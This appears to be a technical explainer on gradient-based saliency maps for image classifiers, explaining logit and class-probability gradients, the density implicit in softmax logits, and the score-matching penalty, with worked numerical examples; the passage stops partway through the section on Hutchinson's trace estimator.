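# Training classifiers with score-matching and generative penalties to make their gradients interpretable

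## Saliency maps, logits and the score of a data distribution

A saliency map is an image that ranks the pixels of another image by their supposed importance to a classifier's output. Engineers use these maps to check which parts of an image a neural network relies on. A common method is to compute the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels and display it as an image. With standard training, the resulting map is often grainy.

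Some researchers change how the classifier is trained but compute the saliency map in the same way. They add a generative objective, which trains the classifier to model what images look like as well as to label them, and the resulting network's gradients look cleaner. It is harder to determine whether the cleaner maps also describe the classifier more accurately.

### From pixels to probabilities

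To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers $x$. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one for each of the red, green and blue intensities at each pixel. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, describe the standard classifier as a function that maps this list to K real numbers, the logits, one per class. The logit $f_i(x)$ can be any number, positive or negative. A formula known as the softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities:

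$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph the logits 3 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse. The exponentials of these logits are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label (0.17 here if that label is dog). The loss contains no term for how likely the photograph is.

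### From a gradient to a map

The logit gradient, $\nabla f_i(x)$, records how fast the dog logit changes when each of the 3,072 numbers is changed slightly on its own, so it has the same shape as the image. Back-propagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the entries in a single backward pass, without changing the numbers one at a time.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify reading this gradient as importance by starting from a linear classifier, $f_i(x)=w_i^\top x+b_i$. There the size of each weight in $w_i$ shows directly how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one photograph a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the entries of the gradient. To get a picture, they take the absolute value of each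 entry and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. A pixel with entries −0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 gets the brightness 0.8. (Their name for the logit is "class score", which is unrelated to the score of a density.)

The procedure discards the gradient's sign, so a pixel that would raise the dog logit if it were brighter can end up the same shade as one that would lower it. The approximation also holds only near the original photograph. The gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which may not match the effect of blanking out a whole region.

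There is also a choice of which output to differentiate. The alternative to the logit gradient is the class-probability gradient, the gradient of the log-probability that the classifier gives to a class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, keep the two apart (they work with the gradient of the loss, which is the class-probability gradient with its sign flipped). The relation between them follows from the softmax:

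$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla f_i(x)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla f_j(x)$$

The class-probability gradient is the logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit gradients. A pixel that raises every logit equally therefore appears in the logit gradient but not in the class-probability gradient. Simonyan and colleagues maximised logits when they synthesised pictures of a class, because a probability can rise merely through a fall in the rival classes' scores. They also tried maximising probabilities and found the pictures less striking. Their reason for using logits is fair if the goal is to see what a class looks like, but weaker if the goal is to learn why the network preferred "dog" to "cat", since that preference depends on the rivals.

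### The score of a distribution

The other gradient depends only on the data distribution, not on a classifier. Suppose photographs come from a probability distribution with density $p(x)$, which is high for lists of numbers that look like photographs and very low for television static. The score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, uses this name but acknowledges that it is slightly loose, since by the conventional definition this is the score with respect to a hypothetical location parameter.

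A Gaussian in one dimension shows what the score does. With mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\log p(x)=-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant},\qquad \frac{d}{dx}\log p(x)=-\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

and for unit variance the score is simply $\mu-x$. Let the mean be 5. At $x=7$ the score is −2, so the likelier inputs lie to the left. At $x=4$ it is +1, and they lie to the right. At the mean it is zero. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, likens it to a restoring force, which pulls harder the further a point has strayed.

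In many dimensions the score of a Gaussian is $-\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. For a given distance from the mean $\mu$, the score is largest along the directions in which the data vary least. Images have many such directions. For example, neighbouring pixels in a clear sky nearly always have similar values, so a single bright pixel is very unlikely, and the score should probably have a large component that makes it match its neighbours. An image's score thus shows how to change each pixel to make the image more typical.

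The score can also be computed without the constant that makes a density over all possible images integrate to one, which nobody can compute. The logarithm turns that constant into an added term, and the gradient removes it. The score still determines the density. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that integrating the score along a line recovers the log-density up to a constant, which normalisation fixes.

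Labelled data have more than one score. The marginal score, $\nabla\log p(x)$, points towards likelier images of any kind, while the class-conditional score, $\nabla\log p(x\mid y)$, points towards likelier images of class $y$, say dogs. Bayes' rule links them. Since $\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)-\log p(y)$, and the last term does not depend on $x$,

$$\nabla\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla\log p(y\mid x)+\nabla\log p(x)$$

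*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024), a manual for a family of generative models, labels the first term on the right "classifier" and the second "unconditional score". A classifier's class-probability gradient would equal the first term if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right.

How much of the class-conditional score comes from each term depends on where the input lies. Take two equally common classes in one dimension, each a Gaussian of unit variance, one with its mean at −2 and the other at +2. For the class at +2 the arithmetic gives:

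| Input $x$ | Class-conditional score | Marginal score | Class-probability gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

At $x=0$, where the classes are equally likely, the class-conditional score reflects only the difference between the classes. By $x=1$, the class at +2 already has a probability of 98%, and nearly all of the score reflects what data look like in general. This one-dimensional example shows that a gradient could match the class-conditional score very well and still contain little information about the choice between classes at inputs where that choice is easy, though it proves nothing about photographs.

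### Plausible maps and faithful maps

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output.

A classifier whose training photographs of dogs were nearly all taken on lawns may end up relying on the grass. Painting the grass grey would then make the dog probability collapse, while painting out the dog would hardly change it. A saliency map that crisply outlined the dog would look convincing but would be wrong about the classifier. A faithful map would highlight the lawn, and a viewer might well conclude that the map was broken.

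Real classifiers do behave like this. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) cites studies in which networks based their outputs on backgrounds, texture and skin tone. It also describes a 2016 demonstration in which LIME, a tool that explains single predictions, showed that a network relied on snow to recognise wolves. That explanation was useful because it revealed a fault in the network. But the paper also cites evidence that practitioners struggle to find such faults with explanations, and it describes a harder case in which an engineer receives a network that detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag on the radiograph, and has no prior reason to suspect the tag.

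Asking people which saliency map looks better cannot show which one reflects what the classifier relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because a person who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. They also reject comparison with human-made labels, since these record what the model should have done. The objection applies to an early success of saliency maps. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs, with some help from colour segmentation, to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. They reached a top-5 error of 46.4% with a network trained only on image labels (the winner, with fuller supervision, had 29.9%). This result is good evidence that the maps can find objects but poor evidence of what the classifier relied on, because the box around a dog would be counted as correct even if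 the classifier had used the grass.

Better tests change the input and measure how the model's output changes. The pixel perturbation test, for example, replaces pixels in the order in which a saliency map ranks them. But erasing parts of an input assumes that the parts contribute independently of one another, as Jacovi and Goldberg note. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about text models, still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree, for particular models and particular inputs. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim, and that a model described this way, which would include a network built to have readable gradients, has to pass the same tests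 as any other.

### Adding a generative term to the loss

The proposal is to train a classifier on the usual cross-entropy loss plus a generative term, so that its logit gradients approximate the score of the data. This makes sense because one can read a classifier's logits as unnormalised log-densities. Building on this reading, Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that the closer this implicit density model is to the true distribution of each class, the more interpretable the gradients should be.

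Researchers have taken four routes to such gradients:

- score matching
- energy-based likelihood
- denoising
- copying gradients from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator

With any of these extra terms, the classifier that relies on grass might start to use the dog, and a saliency map showing a clean outline of the dog would then be accurate. Or the classifier might keep using the grass while its logit gradients take on shapes common in photographs of dogs. The map would look equally good in both cases, but in the second it would mislead more people than the grainy one did.

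The generative term also affects the weights used for classification, so it may reduce accuracy. The remaining questions are how much the maps improve, how much accuracy the classifier loses, and whether the new gradients more faithfully reflect what the classifier relies on.

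## What the mathematics says a logit gradient shows

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that two classifiers can give the same probabilities for every image and still have completely different logit gradients. Their argument applies to any saliency map computed from a logit, including the maps of networks trained with a generative term.

### Adding one function to every logit

Take any function $g(x)$ that turns an image into a single number and add it to all the logits, so that $\tilde f_i(x)=f_i(x)+g(x)$ for every class $i$. The softmax cancels it:

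$$\frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}}=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose $g$ equals 10 on the dog photograph that had the logits 3, 1 and 0. The logits become 13, 11 and 10, and the probabilities are still 84%, 11% and 4%. On another photograph $g$ might equal −2 or 500, again with no effect. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it stays the same too. But every logit gradient has changed by the same vector:

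$$\nabla\tilde f_i(x)=\nabla f_i(x)+\nabla g(x)$$

Nothing restricts $\nabla g$. If $v$ is a picture of a teapot and $c$ is a large number, then $g(x)=c\,v^\top x$ has the gradient $c\,v$ everywhere, so every logit-based saliency map from that network will show a teapot.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did something similar to a real network. They took VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and summed the activations across all channels at the top-left position of its last pooling layer. They added 10 times this sum to every logit. Then they ran Grad-CAM, a method that differentiates an output with respect to a late layer instead of the pixels and draws the result as a coarse heatmap. When they differentiated the logits, the heatmap highlighted the upper-left corner in all three of their examples, where the targets were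 a soccer ball, a maze and a dog. When they differentiated the softmax outputs, the heatmaps were the same as before the alteration. The algebra guarantees that the softmax heatmaps stay the same for any image, so this result does not depend on the three examples.

Further training would not repair the altered network, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the added term is zero. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone with access to a model repository could alter a model this way to discredit it, and that the change would be hard to notice because the outputs are identical. They also think ordinary training could conceivably produce such a network by accident, though they show no case of it.

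The alteration does not need a new connection, because one can choose $g$ by changing an ordinary classifier's existing parameters. In a network whose last layer multiplies feature maps by class weights, one can add the same constant to the weights that link one feature map to all the classes. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) explains that this leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes that feature brighter or dimmer in a class activation map, a heatmap built from those weights.

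Srinivas and Fleuret also found a weaker problem with loss gradients, and therefore with class-probability gradients, which differ from them only in sign. They add a small, high-frequency sine term, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change each entry of its gradient by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while an entry of its gradient can change by 10.

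This failure is different because the ripple does alter the classifier, if only slightly. The new gradient is the correct slope of the altered function, but it no longer predicts the effect of a visible change to the image. Averaging the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the image would smooth away most of the ripple, but it cannot remove $g$, which can be arbitrarily smooth and does not affect the probabilities.

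### The density inside a classifier

If a logit gradient is not determined by the classifier's probabilities, it is natural to ask what it does describe. The answer comes from reading the logits as unnormalised log-densities. Define a joint density over images and labels by

$$p_\theta(x,y=i)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one over all images and classes, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. (For pixels with a limited range of brightness, $Z$ is finite.) Bayes' rule turns this joint density back into class probabilities by dividing $p_\theta(x,y=i)$ by its sum over the classes. $Z$ cancels and the softmax is left. Every softmax classifier is therefore also a density model, whether or not anybody trained it as one.

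With $C$ equally common classes, the density of images within class $i$ is $e^{f_i(x)}$ divided by $Z/C$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes the constant:

$$\nabla\log p_\theta(x\mid y=i)=\nabla f_i(x)$$

The result also holds when the classes are not equally common, because that assumption affects only the constant. A logit gradient is exactly the class-conditional score of the implicit density model. It may differ greatly from the score of real photographs, because nothing yet ties the implicit density to any data. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the implicit density by $e^{g(x)}$. A suitable $g$ can make television static more probable than any photograph without changing how the network classifies photographs.

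Interpreting logits in terms of an implicit density also explains the class images that Simonyan and colleagues synthesised. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that maximising a logit finds the peaks of the implicit density for that class. They conclude that such images may be of limited use for interpreting the classifier, since they are in effect samples from a generative model that shares the classifier's weights.

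### Splitting the gradient in two

The softmax formula gives $\log p(i\mid x)=f_i(x)-\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. Rearranged, it splits each logit into two terms:

$$f_i(x)=\log p(i\mid x)+\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

The sum $\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$ is the implicit density of the image regardless of class, up to the constant $Z$. Taking gradients gives

$$\nabla f_i(x)=\underbrace{\nabla\log p(i\mid x)}_{\text{class-probability gradient}}+\underbrace{\nabla\log p_\theta(x)}_{\text{model's marginal score}}$$

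This is the same division that Bayes' rule gives for the class-conditional score of the true distribution, applied here to the network's own density. The marginal score is the same for every class, so the ten logit gradients of a ten-class network share a common part, and $\nabla g$ is added entirely to that part.

Ordinary training does not directly push the logits' common level up or down. Lerma and Lucas show in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) that the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability, minus one if the class is correct. For the dog photograph, the three derivatives are about −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, which add up to zero apart from rounding. Training therefore pushes the dog logit up by the same total amount as it pushes the others down. Grathwohl and colleagues call the common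 level an extra degree of freedom hidden in the logits.

In a real network all the logits depend on the same weights, so their common level moves during training as a side effect. Where it ends up depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that ordinary training happens to bring the implicit density somewhat close to that of the data, which would explain why the maps of ordinary networks show any structure at all. They leave the reason open, but mention the possibility that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, implicitly penalises large gradients.

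A generative penalty makes $g$ no longer arbitrary, because it trains the network's implicit density to fit the data, and that density depends on $g$. To that extent, the penalty answers the objection about teapots. If it worked perfectly, $\nabla f_i$ would equal the true class-conditional score for every class and every image. The class-probability gradients would also be right, since one can compute them from the logit gradients, and the classifier would be as good as any classifier could be (given the right class frequencies). But its logit gradients would still contain the marginal score of the data.

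In classifier guidance for image generation, a diffusion model supplies the marginal score and a separate classifier supplies only the class-probability gradient. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes a weight that multiplies the classifier's gradient before the two are added. At a weight of 1, the sum is the true conditional score. Above 1, the images usually fit the requested class better but vary less. According to *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026), the practical reason for using a separate classifier is that training one takes much less compute than retraining a generator for each new condition. Because the marginal score comes from another network, researchers in this field would not treat it as information about the classifier.

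### Two Gaussian classes

A made-up example shows how much the marginal score can matter. Suppose there are two equally common classes in two dimensions, both Gaussian with unit variance and uncorrelated coordinates. Class 1 has mean (1, 0) and class 2 has mean (−1, 0). Only the first coordinate carries information about the label, since the second has the same distribution in both classes.

Suppose a network has learned both densities perfectly. Apart from constants, its logits are minus half the squared distance to each mean. At the point (0.5, 2) they are −2.125 and −3.125. They differ by 1, which gives class 1 a probability of about 73%. The score of a unit-variance Gaussian is the mean minus the input, and the remaining gradients follow from it:

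| Gradient at (0.5, 2) | First coordinate (informative) | Second coordinate (uninformative) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-1 score, equal to the class-1 logit gradient | 0.5 | −2 |
| Class-2 score, equal to the class-2 logit gradient | −1.5 | −2 |
| Marginal score | −0.04 | −2 |
| Class-probability gradient for class 1 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Class-1 logit gradient minus class-2 logit gradient | 2 | 0 |

At the point (0.5, 2), a saliency map drawn from the class-1 logit would make the second coordinate four times as bright as the first, even though the classifier's probabilities don't depend on the second coordinate. Moving the point to (0.5, −100) leaves the probability at 73%, whereas moving it to (−0.5, 2) lowers the probability to 27%. The second component of the logit gradient is −2 because 2 is an unusual second coordinate for a point of either class, and the score points back toward more typical values.

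Here the network's density is exactly right, so its logit gradients match the score of the data, yet they still highlight the second coordinate, which the classifier ignores. The gradient is correct in that the density model does depend on that coordinate, but anyone who reads it as an explanation of why the point was assigned to class 1 will be misled.

The cause is again a function common to both logits, here $g(x)=-x_2^2/2$. A second network with logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$ gives the same probabilities at every point, and its class-1 logit gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. Subtracting one logit from the other removes any common function, so both networks have the same difference of logit gradients, (2, 0), and the same class-probability gradient.

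Suppose a third network has two identical logits, both equal to the logarithm of the true marginal density. It gives each class a probability of 50% at every point, so it is useless as a classifier. Its logit gradient at (0.5, 2) is the marginal score, (−0.04, −2). The cosine similarity between this vector and the exact class-1 score is 0.97, where 1 would mean the same direction. So a logit gradient can closely resemble the class-conditional score even when the network has learned nothing about the labels. Such a network can also nearly satisfy a penalty that rewards this resemblance, at least at inputs where the marginal score is large.

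The balance shifts with the input, as in the one-dimensional example, and for photographs it has to be measured. But photographs have thousands of coordinates, and most of the regularities among those coordinates, such as smooth skies and continuous edges, occur in every class.

The common part is useful for generating images. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) shows that, with several Gaussian classes, the class-probability gradient is a combination of differences between class centres, while the logit gradient leads straight to the centre of the requested class. Giving the logit gradient more weight during generation improved the images. Simonyan and colleagues also got their more striking images from logits.

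### Robustness and gradients that lie along the data

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) analyze the same gradients geometrically in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that images lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. They used an estimate of 128 dimensions out of 3,072 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Some directions from any photograph run along the surface to other plausible photographs, such as one with slightly different lighting. These directions form the tangent space. The directions at right angles to it lead off the surface, to images such as speckled noise. A projection matrix $P_x$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the tangent space at $x$.

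Their first theorem equates two ratios for any function $f$ with a single output. One ratio measures robustness. Add small Gaussian noise $u$ to the image, let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of the noise that leads off the manifold, and compare how much the output changes:

$$\rho_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

The other ratio is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold:

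$$\rho_2=\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

In the limit of zero noise, $\rho_1=\rho_2$. The proof uses only a first-order Taylor expansion. Small noise $u$ of variance $\sigma^2$ changes the output by about $\nabla f(x)^\top u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$. For off-manifold noise, the average square is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing the second average by the first cancels $\sigma^2$. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 1 off it, both ratios are 1/10.

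The equivalence is useful because it links tidy gradients to robustness, which is easier to train for. It holds for any differentiable function whose gradient is not zero and for any smooth surface, and it does not depend on labels. Larger noise would require assumptions about how strongly the surface curves, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge.

This generality limits what the theorem implies about classifiers. If $f$ is a logit, the ratios concern the robustness of that logit, including any component it shares with the other logits. Adding to every logit the same function $g$, with a large gradient along the manifold, would make both ratios tiny without changing how the probabilities respond to speckled noise. To draw conclusions about the robustness of the classification, one has to apply the theorem to a probability or a difference of logits.

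### Signal, distractor and the best possible classifier

The second theorem does involve labels. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. In photographs of cats and dogs where the background is unrelated to the animal, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Formally, a mask $m(x)$ marks each pixel with 1 or 0, and the pixels marked 0 must together be statistically independent of the label. The sparsest mask that meets this condition defines the signal.

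The theorem is about the Bayes-optimal classifier, which computes class probabilities from the true class densities. No other classifier has a lower average error. Those densities are zero away from the data manifold, which leaves the classifier undefined there, so the theorem uses a slightly noisy version of the data whose density is nonzero everywhere. Under these assumptions, the classifier's input gradients lie on the signal manifold, so they have no component on the distractor.

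The proof begins with the class-probability gradient, written in terms of the true class-conditional scores:

$$\nabla\log p(y=i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y=i)-\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid y=j)$$

Srinivas and colleagues assume that each score on the right-hand side lies along the data manifold, so their combination does too. On the distractor pixels, every class has the same score, say $d(x)$, because the distractor is independent of the label. The right-hand side there becomes $d(x)-\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,d(x)$, which is zero because the probabilities add up to one.

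The subtraction removes $d(x)$ from the class-probability gradient, but each class-conditional score still contains it. In the two-Gaussian example, the second coordinate is the distractor and $d(x)$ is −2, so the second entry is −2 in the score of class 1 and 0 in the class-probability gradient. The theorem therefore supports reading class-probability gradients as maps of the signal, but it does not support reading the score, or a logit gradient that matches the score, in the same way.

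Srinivas and colleagues propose that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. In their experiments, they take gradients before the softmax and measure how similar they are to a diffusion model's score. The Bayes-optimal gradient can't be computed for photographs, so they use the score as a substitute because both lie on the data manifold. They list this approximation among their limitations. But the data manifold includes the distractor, so a gradient that closely matches the score could be following the signal, the distractor or both.

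The theorem also needs a stronger kind of independence than its definition of a distractor requires. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) contains an example that shows why, although it was built for another purpose. The two classes have the same means as in the example above, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the noise in the two coordinates is correlated. The second coordinate on its own is independent of the label, so it counts as a distractor, yet the best classifier uses it. If the noise has equal variance in both coordinates and a correlation of 0.8, that classifier weights the coordinates in the ratio 1 to −0.8.

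The reason is clearest in the extreme case, where the first coordinate is the label plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The second coordinate on its own carries no information about the label, but subtracting it from the first recovers the label exactly. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The proof fails at the claim that all classes share the same distractor score, which is true only if the distractor is independent of the label given the signal. In a photograph, a background shadow might be a suppressor variable, since it could be equally common with cats and dogs and still help a classifier correct for the lighting on the animal.

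Wilming and colleagues criticize gradients for giving importance to a suppressor, because their definition requires an important feature to be statistically associated with the label. The gradient is still faithful to the classifier, whose output does depend on that coordinate. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates the two standards by listing the features related to the label apart from the features that influence the model. A saliency map that showed only the signal would satisfy the data-based definition but would be unfaithful to this classifier.

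The theorem is also of little use for images that have no distractor. Srinivas and colleagues note that plain handwritten digits have none, since the background is empty. A dataset with many very different classes may have none either, because the background already identifies the class. The whole image is then signal, so requiring the gradient to lie on the signal manifold restricts nothing. In the example of dogs on lawns, if dogs appear on grass more often than other animals do, the grass is part of the signal, and the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier may well highlight it. Real classifiers are never quite Bayes-optimal, and the theorem does not cover one that has learned an accidental pattern in a distractor, which is the kind of fault an engineer would use a saliency map to find.

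### Before or after the softmax

Most of the argument so far favours gradients taken after the softmax, and Lerma and Lucas add a reason based on training. The loss depends only on the correct class's probability, so the gradient of that one softmax output captures a pixel's whole effect on the loss, whereas working from the logits would require the gradients of all of them. Designers also train a network to produce particular probabilities and never set targets for the logits themselves.

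The main argument for logits is saturation. When a classifier is very confident, its probability can hardly rise any further, and the gradient after the softmax almost vanishes. With two classes,

$$\nabla\log p(1\mid x)=\big(1-p(1\mid x)\big)\big(\nabla f_1(x)-\nabla f_2(x)\big)$$

In the two-Gaussian example, the first entry of this gradient is 0.54 at $x_1=0.5$, 0.005 at $x_1=3$ (where the probability is 99.8%), and 0.00009 at $x_1=5$. A uniform factor does no harm when drawing a single map, because the map can be brightened to fill the available range. But Srinivas and Fleuret warn that for confident predictions, noise left over from training can easily dominate such small gradients. Trained classifiers are confident about most ordinary photographs, so small gradients are common.

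The equation also contains a remedy, because the difference of logit gradients stays at 2 throughout. For more than two classes one can divide the class-probability gradient by $1-p(i\mid x)$, which gives

$$\nabla\log\frac{p(i\mid x)}{1-p(i\mid x)}=\nabla f_i(x)-\sum_{j\neq i}q_j(x)\,\nabla f_j(x),\qquad q_j(x)=\frac{p(j\mid x)}{1-p(i\mid x)}$$

The left-hand side is the gradient of the log-odds of class $i$. The weights $q_j$ sum to one, so any function $g$ cancels. The factor that vanishes at high confidence is also gone. For the dog photograph, the weights are 73% for cat and 27% for horse, and the map shows what favours dog over that mixture. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examined an earlier, similar proposal. Its reviewers found it almost obvious that a contrast between classes would beat a plain logit, and valued the work for proving that back-propagating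 from a softmax output already gives such a weighted contrast.

The choice also matters in networks that nobody has tampered with. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, to a language model answering 120 questions. He ranked the words of each prompt by their importance to the same output, measured as a logit, a log-probability or a probability. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. At any single input, the gradients of a probability and its logarithm point in the same direction, so the disagreement between those two rankings must come from the averaging, which weights parts of the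 path differently for each measure. The correlations show that the three measures are not interchangeable, but they don't show which ranking is the most faithful.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some evidence in favour of logits. It uses networks with a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a chosen output, so the researchers know which pixels matter. Gradient-based methods located the trigger better when they explained logits than when they explained probabilities, though the gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. Saturation may account for part of the gap, since a network is probably very confident when the trigger is present. Still, the result is a fair objection to the view that a logit gradient is meaningless on its own. Mathematically the gradient can be anything, but in these networks it evidently contained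 useful information about the trigger.

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer outputs after the softmax, but accept that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits. In their preliminary tests, maps from log-probabilities mostly looked the same as those from probabilities.

Their advice concerns networks with ordinary training, which does not control the part common to all the logits. A generative penalty trains that part to follow the data, so good results with ordinary logits may not hold for penalised networks. It therefore makes sense to draw a penalised network's log-odds gradient next to its logit gradient, which takes one more backward pass. If the dog's outline is sharp in the logit map but missing from the log-odds map, it came from the network's model of what photographs look like.

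## How a score-matching penalty is computed and stabilised

Training needs a loss that measures how far the logit gradient is from the score of the data. This distance can't be computed directly because the score of real photographs is unknown. Hyvärinen showed that an equivalent loss can be computed from only example images and derivatives of the model.

### From a distance to a formula

Score matching minimises half the average squared distance between the model's score and the data's score:

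$$J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\nabla\log p_\theta(x)-\nabla\log p(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Multiplying out the square gives three terms. The squared length of the data's score doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it. The squared length of the model's score needs only the model. That leaves the product of the two scores, which still contains the unknown density $p$. In one dimension, with $s(x)$ for the model's score, it is

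$$-\int p(x)\,\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\,s(x)\,dx=-\int p'(x)\,s(x)\,dx=\int p(x)\,s'(x)\,dx$$

The derivative of $\log p$ is $p'/p$, so the density cancels in the first step. The second step is integration by parts, which moves the derivative from $p$ to $s$ (it requires $p(x)s(x)$ to go to zero far from the data). The last integral is just the average of $s'$ over the data, which one can estimate from samples. The same works for each pixel value separately, and adding them all up gives

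$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x)\big)+\tfrac12\lVert\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\rVert^2\Big]+\text{constant}$$

Here $\nabla^2$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and the trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. In a classifier, $\log p_\theta(x\mid y=i)$ is the logit $f_i(x)$ plus a constant, so both terms are computed from the logit's derivatives and averaged over the training images of class $i$.

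Suppose the data are standard normal in one dimension and the logit is $f(x)=-ax^2/2$, whose implicit density is a Gaussian with variance $1/a$. The logit's gradient is $-ax$ and its second derivative is $-a$. Since $x^2$ averages 1, the loss is $-a+a^2/2$. The loss is −0.375 at $a=0.5$ and 0 at $a=2$, and it reaches its minimum of −0.5 at $a=1$, where the implicit density matches the true density. Half the mean squared distance between the model and data scores is $(a-1)^2/2$, which equals the loss plus ½.

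The squared gradient alone is smallest at $a=0$, where the density is completely flat. The trace counteracts this flattening because it falls as the peak at the data gets sharper. Hyvärinen compares the trace to a normalisation term because it prevents the model from assigning the same density to everything. He also proved that $J$ is zero only when the model's density equals that of the data, provided the model can represent that density and is positive everywhere.

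For a classifier, the formula has two limitations. First, it contains only derivatives, so adding 5 to the dog logit on every image would change the probabilities but not the penalty. Cross-entropy alone sets the classes' relative levels. Second, the formula evaluates the dog logit only at photographs of dogs, so in practice the penalty does not directly train that logit's gradient at a photograph of a cat. The log-odds gradient there depends on both logits, but the penalty has trained only the cat logit at that photograph. In theory, evaluating the dog logit only at photographs of dogs is enough, because the density of dogs is positive everywhere.

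### Why the trace is expensive

One backward pass computes the gradient, but the diagonal of the Hessian needs another pass for each entry of the gradient. That means 3,072 passes for a CIFAR photograph and 150,528 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph. In *Sliced Score Matching* (2019), Song, Garg and colleagues cite an argument that no algorithm is likely to extract the diagonal from an arbitrary network in a fixed number of passes. They tried exact score matching on handwritten digits of only 784 pixels, using a network with 20 hidden layers. One epoch took about 7 hours, and a 12-gigabyte graphics card could hold at most 24 images at a time. *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) still treats the exact trace as infeasible at 256 dimensions and uses a different training objective.

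### Random projections

Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace of the Hessian $H$ by averaging $v^\top Hv$ over random vectors $v$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average approaches the trace as the number of draws grows, because the products of different entries of $v$ average to zero and the squares average to one.

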